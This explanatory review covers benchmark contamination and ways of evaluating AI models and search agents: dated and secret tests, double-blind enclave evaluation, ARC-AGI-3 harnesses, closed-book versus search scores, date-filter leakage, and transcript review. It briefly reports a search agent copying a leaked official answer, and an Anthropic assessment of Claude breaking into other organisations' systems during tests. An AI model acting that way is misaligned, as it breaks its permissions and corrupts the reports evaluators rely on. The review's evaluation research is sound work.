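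This is strong evidence of exposure. To find out how exposure had affected the training results, the team wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length, so that no model could have seen the answers. On these problems, correct rewards improved the model but random ones did not. The apparent benefit of random rewards therefore probably depended on the contaminated tests, perhaps because any training made the model more likely to reproduce what it had memorised. However, long arithmetic expressions are a different kind of task from competition mathematics, so the two sets of questions differ in more than novelty.

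Some benchmarks add new questions regularly. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests along with their publication dates. In tests reported at its launch in 2024, DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on one contest site's problems published from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones, while OpenAI's models were fairly steady. SWE-rebench collects dated issues from GitHub in the same way, and its leaderboard marks results where the tasks are older than the model's release.

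New questions may be harder than old ones, so the steady scores matter as much as the falling ones. Suppose model A falls from 80% on last year's questions to 70% on this year's. Model B, whose training ended before either set appeared, falls from 75% to 68%. The new questions seem to be about 7 points harder. If the extra difficulty affects both models equally, only about 3 points of A's drop are left to explain.

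Human results can serve the same purpose for competitions. *MathArena* (2025), by Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, compared models with the people who took each AIME. Most models ranked higher among the 2024 contestants than among the 2025 contestants, which the team took as a strong sign that the 2024 problems were in their training data. The models still did well on some harder competitions from 2025.

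A question dated after a model's stated cutoff may not be new to the model. A developer may fine-tune the model on later material or update it without changing its name, and a contest setter may unknowingly reuse a problem that someone posted years before. Mythos 5.1's ArXivMath score is open to this doubt because the problems come from the month of its cutoff. With only 49 problems, the score also has a margin of error of up to about 8 points, so a modest drop the next month would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Evaluators can reduce both sources of doubt by leaving a gap of several months after the cutoff and pooling the questions that follow, but by then other people may have posted the solutions. Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty, but they suit only the strongest models.

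### Secret questions

A held-out test doesn't depend on dates, because its questions never become public. But developers can still learn from the scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a company that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and then published the best one's score.

The same practice would inflate scores on a secret test. If 27 equally good versions each had an 80% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 1.8 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 3.6 points too high on average. Developers who then build on that version and test again gradually fit their models to questions they have never read. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025)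 counts about 10,000 evaluations in four years of competitions on the original ARC puzzles, and the benchmark's creators suspected that entrants had overfitted to the secret set.

The questions can also leak. An evaluator can download an open-weight model and test it in private, but a proprietary model runs on its developer's computers, so the evaluator has to send the questions there. Developers often promise not to log or train on the questions, and the evaluator has to trust that promise.

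*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way around this, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, without showing Google the prompts or receiving the model's weights. A second pilot, with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used that institute's own prompts.

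Both pilots relied on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chips also sign a fingerprint of the running software. Each side checks that this fingerprint matches the software it agreed to before sending its material. Google then sent the encrypted weights, and AVERI sent the encrypted prompts. The model answered inside the enclave, and AVERI decrypted the outputs. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the coordinating software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the responses either.

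AVERI's prompts came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark about dangerous requests, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. No model had processed them before. Trask and colleagues describe how the test worked but give no scores, so outsiders can learn from the pilot that such testing is possible, but nothing new about the model's abilities.

AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. Each side was originally going to check the other's code, or at least confirm that any hidden parts could only call harmless functions. But Google's model depended on internal code too difficult to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of it and accepted the arrangement without doing so. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint. The technique is best at protecting questions from future training, and it cannot show whether the model has already trained on similar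 ones.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games designed to be unfamiliar to people and machines. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then apply them in later, harder levels.

The ARC Prize Foundation changed the format partly because it suspected that developers had trained for the older puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. This suggests that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. A developer could also have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions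 with a program, and train the model on the correct ones. Eventually, few secret puzzles would be unlike anything the model had practised.

The new benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing companies' models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The foundation made the secret games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so that practising on the public set would help less. It kept only games that at least two of ten ordinary people could finish on their first attempt.

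Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. If h is the number for a typical successful human and a the number for the AI, the score for a level is:

(h/a)²

The formula caps the score of players that do better than the human. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models, at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. A slow success scores very little, so these models may have finished more than 1% of the levels. The foundation also stopped a model after about five times as many actions as the human took, when finishing the level would score only about 4%.

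Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a second setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, which Faisal (2026) called "a special test setup" in *ARC Prize 2026*.

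Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher of the September scores to the harness, the program surrounding the model. Some harnesses supply much of the ability. In the foundation's early trials, researchers built harnesses after studying three public games. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0.0% on a different game. The researchers had put strategies into the harness that suited only some games.

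The adapted setup for Astra seems different, since preserving the model's own reasoning does not tell it how to play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that the same two changes tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are general settings that any programmer using the model can switch on. If capability belongs to the whole system, GPT-6.2 Astra's score is 100%. The 70.3% is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions. Neither setup gives the model answers to look up, so the setups differ in what it can remember during a game, not in what it memorised in training.

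Neither score is likely to come from recalling particular solutions, because the games were secret, although the foundation accepts a small risk that the semi-private ones will leak when it sends them to companies' servers. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation wants its official scores to cover only systems that nobody has prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but it cannot inspect a proprietary model's training data, and developers have had 25 public games to imitate since March. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the earlier puzzles, warns that high scores on them may come mostly from huge amounts of artificial practice data.

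The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by reports that Astra writes down a game's rules in a compact symbolic form. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the robustness of that ability "THE key question". Even if a model had learned to do this from thousands of practice games, it would still be working out the rules of each new one. The scores don't show how different a game could be before the method stopped working.

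The foundation's competition is more tightly controlled. Entrants' programs run offline on the fully private games, so they can't search the web and the games never go to a company's server. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 edition with 72.56%. But the team built its program to play ARC-AGI-3, so the score shows what people can achieve by preparing for this kind of game. The foundation tries to exclude the effect of such preparation from its official leaderboard.

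### Practice on the type of task

A model can therefore score higher on a secret test without seeing any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". Examples include adding question-and-answer exercises to the training data and choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but found that it distorts comparisons between models.

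They compared 56 open-weight models on GSM8K and on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size and amount of training, they fitted this equation:

A = α·max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C the computing power used in training, cₑ the point where models start to do better than guessing, and r the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The key number is θ, the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

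The team then trained every model on the same extra material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, none of it from the tests themselves. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. When the team gave this training to only some of the older models, those models gained a similar advantage over the rest, which again disappeared once all the models had been trained.

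Memorised test questions could not easily explain this pattern, and a further experiment made that explanation even less likely. On two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI), newer models had no advantage when the evaluators checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. The newer models did much better when the evaluators listed the same answers as options A to D. Both formats required the same facts, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

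Equal practice is a useful correction for open-weight models, but outsiders usually cannot apply it to proprietary ones. Checking for copied questions does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes 1,535 practice tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. The developers compared these tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact copies, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. Such a search can remove overlapping questions, but the remaining tasks still give a model practice at the same kind of work.

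Whether that practice should count as capability depends on what people want the score to predict. A company that needs a model to fix bugs has no reason to mind that it trained on many others. Getting better at picking from multiple-choice options is of little use to someone who will ask open questions. If a test is meant to show how a model handles a kind of task nobody prepared it for, as ARC-AGI-3 is, preparation defeats that purpose, even though the model really has learned to play the games.

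Evaluators can partly check what a model gained from practising for a test by testing the same skill in another form. Olmo 3's gains from rewritten MBPP exercises carried over to HumanEval, which justified saying that it had become better at programming, whereas its gains on MuSR justified only a claim about MuSR. With a proprietary model, evaluators don't know which other forms it practised, so a test created after the model's release is more convincing than one that was already popular.

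## Testing agents with search removed, restricted or frozen

Outsiders can't change what a proprietary model learned in training, but they can often control what it looks up. The simplest experiment is to give an agent the same questions with and without a search tool and compare the scores. They can also restrict it to a fixed set of documents, remove particular pages from that set, or filter out pages published after a certain date.

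### The same questions without search

OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find but easy to check. For one of them, an agent has to identify a paper about making bread. The clues are that it covers cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, that it appeared before June 2023, and that it had three authors, one of whom had been an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom held a PhD.

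Models can answer a surprising number of such questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports closed-book tests of recent models on BrowseComp and three other benchmarks. Each model had four attempts at every question, and at least one right answer counted as solving it (pass@4). Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, which is supposed to test searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, where a good closed-book score is no surprise, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 solved 50.2%, and search added only 8 points.

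MiniMax's 44.5% is a pass@4 score, meaning the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in four attempts. Repeated attempts raise the score of a model that guesses, and models in the closed-book test were told to make their best guess when uncertain. A model with an independent 13.7% chance of guessing the right answer on each attempt would also score 44.5%, because 1 − 0.863⁴ = 0.445. A user who asked each question only once might therefore get far fewer right answers.

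Closed-book scores also don't show where the knowledge came from. A model may have trained on leaked BrowseComp answers, or it may have read about the bread paper and its authors without ever seeing the question. *LiveBrowseComp* stresses the second possibility, which a search of the training data for test questions would miss.

### What the gain from search measures

Search raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points, from 44.5% to 73.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%. DeepSeek's larger gain doesn't necessarily mean it is much better at searching, because it had 79.6 points left to gain and MiniMax had only 55.5.

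The gain also combines several effects. Search can correct a wrong answer, which raises the score, or overturn a right one, which lowers it. If it confirms a right answer, the score stays the same, even if finding the confirmation took skill. Let c be the closed-book score, f the share of unsolved questions that the model solves with search, and o the share of solved questions that it then gets wrong. The gain G is:

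G = (1 − c)·f − c·o

If search never overturned a right answer (o = 0), f would be 0.285/0.555, or 51%, for MiniMax and 0.494/0.796, or 62%, for DeepSeek. If it overturned 20% of them (o = 0.2), f would be about 67% for both models, and DeepSeek would have no advantage. The totals are compatible with either case, so evaluators would have to compare the two runs question by question to find o.

Even f can reflect memory as well as search skill. Suppose a model half-remembers three papers about bread and can't tell which one fits the clues. Closed-book, it picks the wrong one, but with search it looks up all three and finds the right authors. The whole success counts towards the gain, though the model might never have found the paper without remembering it.

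Differences in the set-up can affect the gain from search too. The researchers switched off DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning for the closed-book test, which may have lowered its score and made search look more useful. They also give the closed-book score as 20.4 in one place and 22.5 in another.

### A fixed collection of documents

An agent tested on the live web may get different results a month later because pages have changed or the search company has adjusted its ranking. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), by Chen, Ma and colleagues, therefore replaces the web with 100,195 saved documents.

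To build the collection, the team gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and had it find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, marking the passages that justified each clue and looking for replacements where the evidence was insufficient. The team kept 830 of the original 1,266 questions. Each has about six documents with evidence, and about three of those contain the answer. The team also added pages that came up in related searches but didn't help, so that agents would have to sift through them.

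Because the documents stay the same, researchers can change one part of the system at a time. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, with no search and with two retrievers, the programs that pick documents for a query. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares meanings, so it can match "bakery" with a page about bread.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
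|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |

Search raised GPT-5's score by 30 points with one retriever and 44 with the other. Changing only the retriever more than doubled the scores of Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. An agent's published score therefore depends partly on its search engine, which is another reason not to treat the gain from search as a property of the model.

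The team also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence for each question, and it answered 93.5% correctly, so most of the difficulty was in finding the documents rather than working out the answer from them. The team thought the high closed-book scores of GPT-5 and o3 might mean that BrowseComp was in their training data. A fixed collection keeps an agent away from answers leaked on the live web, which Anthropic has reported for BrowseComp, but the model can still use anything it has memorised.

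### Removing the documents that support the answer

*LiveBrowseComp* used this collection for a harsher test. It deleted every document that the students had marked as evidence and left only the unhelpful ones, so agents could search as usual but would never find support for the right answer.

All six models did worse than they had with no tools. The average share of questions solved fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. Kimi-K2.6 dropped from 25.5% to 2.3%, and MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%. MiniMax therefore failed at least 82% of the questions it had previously solved from memory.

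These results show that an agent's open-book score can be lower than its closed-book score, even though an agent that finds nothing useful could still give the answer it would have given without search. If an agent scores 40% without search and 70% with it, evaluators can't assume that it kept all of its original correct answers and that search added the other 30 percentage points.

A closed-book score is better treated as a minimum estimate of what a model knows, though lucky guesses can make it too high even for that. It also misses partial knowledge that becomes useful only once the agent starts searching.

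The researchers concluded that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and get lost when they can't. That may be right, but the instructions could also explain the fall. The models were told to commit to a best guess when they had no tools, but to investigate rigorously, cross-check sources and answer once they had enough information when they did. An agent following the tool-use instructions might well withhold an answer it remembered but couldn't verify, and many users would want it to. Repeating the blocked test with the instruction to guess would show how much of the fall came from caution.

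The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. In every model they examined, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document, and the share rose above 60% late in the search. When agents retrieved supporting evidence, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

A query that starts from a guess can still be good research. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes a question about the official bird of an unnamed place, with clues about its capitol building, population growth and governor. Kimi K2.6 tried one American state capital after another, checked each against the clues, and arrived at Idaho and the mountain bluebird. The list of capitals came from memory, but the model didn't know the answer beforehand.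 GLM 5.1 also guessed, but it settled on Uttarakhand in India and explained away the clues that didn't fit.

Liu and Zhu also report results that seem to contradict the claim that agents rely on memory. They ran six open-weight models on BrowseComp-Plus with the same retriever. On 366 questions, some agents found a document containing the answer and others didn't. On those questions, the agents that found one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

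These figures are compatible with the high closed-book scores. An agent that remembers the bread paper will probably search for its title and find it, so it is counted among the agents that found the document. The 2.2% covers only agents that failed to find it, and they are the least likely to have known what to look for. Liu and Zhu accept that they can't separate skill at writing queries from knowledge that makes the queries better. They do show that the number of searches alone doesn't explain the scores. GLM 5.1 scored highest, at 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches per question, while gpt-oss-120b scored 38.0% with a median of 33.

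### Questions about the previous 90 days

*LiveBrowseComp* makes memory less useful with 335 new questions that depend on facts published in the previous 90 days. The questions draw on lesser-known recent events from databases of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes. One question leads to an eight-minute film released in March 2026. The solver learns that one artist both directed and starred in it, and that one of its production companies has the same name as a budgeting method that starts every cycle from zero.

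Other people then checked each question and removed it if older pages could replace all the recent ones, or if any of three solvers found the answer within 30 minutes.

Every model scored below 2% closed-book, so they could answer almost none of the questions from memory. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, well below their BrowseComp scores of 51% to 77%. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its results table range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with nine of the 11 models between 27 and 36.

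The new questions may simply be harder. To check, the researchers had a separate group of people work on both benchmarks, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the new questions are not harder for people. They may still be harder for agents, because the agents all used one search service, which may cover obscure new pages poorly.

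MiniMax M2.5, which had the best closed-book score on BrowseComp, came last on the new questions, as one would expect if memory had raised its earlier score. The researchers argue that BrowseComp rankings no longer predict performance reliably, but the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order. With 335 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so some of the changes in rank are probably due to chance.

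*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, with answers based on facts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% on the English questions with tools and 9.0% without, and 38.3% and 14.0% on the Chinese ones. The scores without tools are low but well above those on LiveBrowseComp, perhaps because the model's training data included early 2026 or some answers could be guessed. The questions are also less reliable. When people checked a sample of 400, only 87.8% passed every test of accuracy and clarity.

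The same team limited agents to 40 tool calls per question, which had a large effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% in English on its "high" reasoning setting but only 16.5% on the maximum setting, where it went over the limit on three quarters of the questions. An evaluator who saw only the 16.5% might have blamed poor search skills or a lack of memorised answers.

Both benchmarks will lose their advantage as developers train models on later text. Wang and colleagues plan to replace their questions once a year and remove any that most leading models can answer without tools.

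BrowseComp scores can still be useful even if agents do worse on new questions, because someone asking about an event from 2002 benefits when an agent combines what it remembers with what it finds. The newer questions are a better test of whether an agent can find things that no model could already know.

### Controlled worlds and the real web

In *Demystifying Deep Search*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited a copy of Wikipedia to control what agents could find. In one question, the agent has to name the father of Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer. Kane's real Wikipedia page probably names his father, but the team removed that link and found a longer route. Kane's page mentions his brother Chad, Chad's page mentions their stepmother Nicole, and Nicole's page mentions her husband, Graham Cornes. The team then hid each name everywhere except on the previous page in the chain, so an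 agent could find Graham only by following the whole route.

This benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 such questions. Because there is only one route, the team could see where an agent stopped. If an agent missed a step, they asked the model about that fact separately, for example by having it complete the sentence "Kane Cornes has brother". They could then tell whether the agent lacked a fact or had all of them, from search or memory, but failed to combine them.

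The best of 25 models, o3-Pro, answered 56% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 had all the necessary facts for 79% but answered only 50.5% correctly. gpt-oss-120b had all the facts for only 16% but answered 24% correctly, so some of its correct answers must have come from guesses or from remembering the answer without the chain. Song and colleagues had tried to prevent this by dropping any question that one model, Qwen3-235B, could answer unaided, but other models may know things it doesn't.

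Chen and colleagues built a simulated search engine for their invented future events that reveals a fact only when the agent's query is about a single detail, and returns irrelevant results for broader queries. Qwen3-32B answered 91% of the questions when it was given all the facts, but 18% when it had to search for them. Advice on how to write suitable queries raised this to 27%. Real search engines often answer broad queries, so part of the low score is due to a rule that the agent would never meet in normal use.

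Evaluators can repeat a test exactly if they fix every document, but a collection assembled around the questions is less varied than the web and in some ways easier to search. BrowseComp-Plus, for example, contains only text, with no interactive pages or video. GPT-5 scored 59.9% when it used Google and 70.1% when it searched the saved documents with the better retriever.

Liu and Zhu roughly checked how well their results carry over to the live web by running four of their agents there on 200 BrowseComp questions. GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed in first and second place, with scores 10 and 7 points lower than on the fixed collection. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell from 55.2% to 30.5% and dropped behind Tongyi DeepResearch, which it had beaten on the fixed collection. The two sets of questions differ, so the web is not the only possible cause, but the change in order is a reason for some caution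 about rankings from a fixed collection.

Researchers have moved some of the BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix, a larger set of web pages that other people had gathered for unrelated reasons. The version used in *CORE* (2026) has 553 million documents, over 5,000 times as many as the BrowseComp-Plus collection, so it is closer to the scale of the web. However, the researchers kept only questions for which ClimbMix held evidence.

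*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that small agents trained on the live web did consistently better than those trained on saved or simulated pages. The agents differed in other ways too, but if a simulation is poor for learning to search, it may also be poor for testing that skill. *DR³-Eval* (2026), however, calls the volatility of the live web a fundamental problem for evaluation.

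Evaluators can also report results under several conditions to show how much each source of information contributes. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the earlier papers that inspired a piece of research. It runs the task closed-book, with the agent naming up to 30 papers from memory, then with a local collection limited by date, and then with web search added. With web search, the agent may find the finished paper and copy its bibliography.

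### Searching the past

Date limits matter most in tests of forecasting. Waiting to see whether a model's predictions come true can take years, so researchers often use events that have already happened. They choose a date, let the agent search only for pages from before it, and ask it to predict what happened next. The test works only if neither the training data nor the search results contain later information. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events is unreliable.

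In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues explain why the date filters on ordinary search engines don't keep later information out. Site owners update pages without changing the publication date, an old article may have a sidebar with current headlines, and sometimes the search engine has the wrong date. The team searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. They got a page dated January 14 that mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which wasn't announced until October.

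Search rankings can leak later information even when every page predates the cutoff. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of before the COVID-19 pandemic. The search engine may have ranked these old pages highly because of what people came to care about later. Paleka and colleagues present this as a strong suspicion, since outsiders can't see how the ranking works.

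El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often search engines' date filters let later information through in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, collected about 100 pages for each through Google's date filter, and had a language model check the pages for later information. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%. These figures are approximate, since the model's grades matched human ones on about three quarters of a sample.

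One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database published in 2017 but updated until 2023, and a 2016 article with a link to news of a launch in December 2023. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the results included a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war, which was a clue that the answer was no.

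To see how much this could distort a test, the team gave pages to gpt-oss-120b and had it forecast 93 yes-or-no events from 2025. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it away, so all of the measurable improvement came from the leaks. A typical test would probably be less distorted, because the team had picked questions with a known leak and supplied the leaky pages without any others.

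The choice of questions can also reveal answers, as Paleka and colleagues point out. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and a researcher put the question to a model in 2025. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so if the model has information that it is 2025 and that the researcher already has the answer, it can infer that the answer is "no" without looking up or remembering her death.

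Researchers can avoid most leaks from web pages by saving copies of the web at regular intervals and letting agents search only those. If a present-day search engine ranks the saved pages, the ranking may still reveal later information. Paleka and colleagues suggest simple word matching or an older retriever instead, though this gives worse search results. None of these measures helps if the model learned the outcome in training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes estimating that effect by comparing a model's errors on events before and after its training cutoff, using human forecasts from the time to measure how hard each event was to predict.

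Some groups avoid the problem by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. No page or training set can contain the outcome, but the results may arrive after the developer has replaced the model.

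## Records of agents finding answers during tests

Developers usually test search agents on the live web, where they can't remove every page that contains an answer, but they can check the transcripts afterwards. A transcript can show directly whether an agent saw the answer, and often whether it used it, because many agents write down why they chose an answer.

### How reviewers read transcripts

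The quickest check uses only the addresses of the pages an agent found. A program flags the transcript if an address contains the benchmark's name or belongs to a site that hosts test files. This takes so little computation that it can be run on any number of transcripts, but an address doesn't show whether the page contained the answer, and the program misses leaks on sites that aren't on its list.

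A program can also compare each page with the question. One measure is the length of the longest run of characters they share, divided by the length of the question. For example, the question "How many positive divisors does the number 2025 have?" has 53 characters. A forum post with the words "How many positive divisors does 2025 have?" shares a run of 32, so the overlap is about 60%. A high overlap suggests that the agent found the question, though perhaps without an answer.

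For harder cases, reviewers can give a language model the question, the correct answer and the page's text, and have it judge whether the page reveals the answer. The model can recognise a paraphrase, but it also makes mistakes, so people check its judgements. If they read only the transcripts it flagged, they can measure its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. To measure its recall, the share of real cases that it flagged, they also have to read transcripts it didn't flag.

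A search of transcripts for leaked answers can miss cases, as one of Anthropic's searches for break-ins did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A program first looked for web addresses and other signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. An earlier search, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, had missed a group that included one of the four known incidents.

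### Copies of tests on Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and runs benchmarks, tested three search agents from Perplexity. They used Humanity's Last Exam, the science test GPQA, and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A program flagged every question for which an agent had retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face. The table shows the percentage of questions flagged.

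| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36 | 1.20 | 2.34 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44 | 1.11 | 1.90 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36 | 0.99 | 4.15 |

The team summarises this as about 3% of questions. That fits Humanity's Last Exam, but the share across all the runs together is 2.1%.

For Humanity's Last Exam, the program looked for addresses containing both "huggingface" and "hle", so it would also have matched a Hugging Face dataset with "athletes" in its address. The published code is case-sensitive, so it would have missed a copy labelled "HLE" unless the team had first converted the addresses to lower case.

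Some transcripts leave little doubt that the agent used an answer it found. In one, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer, found the official answer in a copy of the test that someone had uploaded, and submitted that instead. It would probably have got the question wrong without the copy, so the transcript is also good evidence that its success depended on finding the answer.

To measure the effect more generally, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the flagged questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Both runs used the same questions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the drop. On GPQA, the agents had done no better on flagged questions than on the rest, but blocking the site still lowered Sonar Deep Research's score on the flagged ones. The effect hadn't shown up in the first comparison, perhaps because the flagged questions were harder.

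The effect on a benchmark's total score is the share of questions affected multiplied by the drop on those questions. If the 15% means percentage points, then for Sonar Pro on Humanity's Last Exam it is:

0.0336 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points

That is about 13 answers out of 2,500, which would seldom change anyone's opinion of a model but could change a ranking. The team gives the example of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were only 2.2 points apart on this test.

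Agents may also have found answers on sites other than Hugging Face. If they did so for another 10% of the questions, with the same effect on accuracy, that would add 1.5 points. The team looked for signs of such leaks by limiting searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, most clearly for Sonar Deep Research on the former, so later pages had been raising scores. Some of those pages may have been papers or blog posts that quoted the questions, but others may just have contained useful information. The filter also relied on dates, which some pages lack.

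The 3% figure doesn't apply to other companies' agents either. The team tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and they almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

### Leaked medical questions

Medical exam questions are on many revision sites and forums, so a check of one host would miss most copies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, searched more widely, using six medical benchmarks and mainly one agent, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch. They distinguish three grades of leakage:

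- In *benchmark metadata leakage*, the search results include an address that names the benchmark or belongs to a site known for hosting datasets or exam questions.
- In *question-context leakage*, the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer.
- In *explicit answer leakage*, the agent retrieves the question and the answer together.

They detected the first grade from addresses and the second from overlapping text, and had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judge whether the answer was there. On Medbullets, a set of questions for medical students, people checked all the judge's work. Every leaked answer it reported was real, and it found 83.3% of the leaks. That percentage is very uncertain because the judge found only 10 leaks. If there were 12 in all, the true rate could be from about 55% to 95%. On MedQA, based on the US medical licensing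 exam, people checked only the flagged cases and confirmed 94.85% of them.

The number of leaked answers varied widely between the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer retrieved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 149 | 3 | 2.0% |
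| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9% |

MedMCQA comes from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India, and many websites have copied its questions. The team left out the shorter half of the questions, which tend to test only factual recall, so the share for the whole benchmark may be different.

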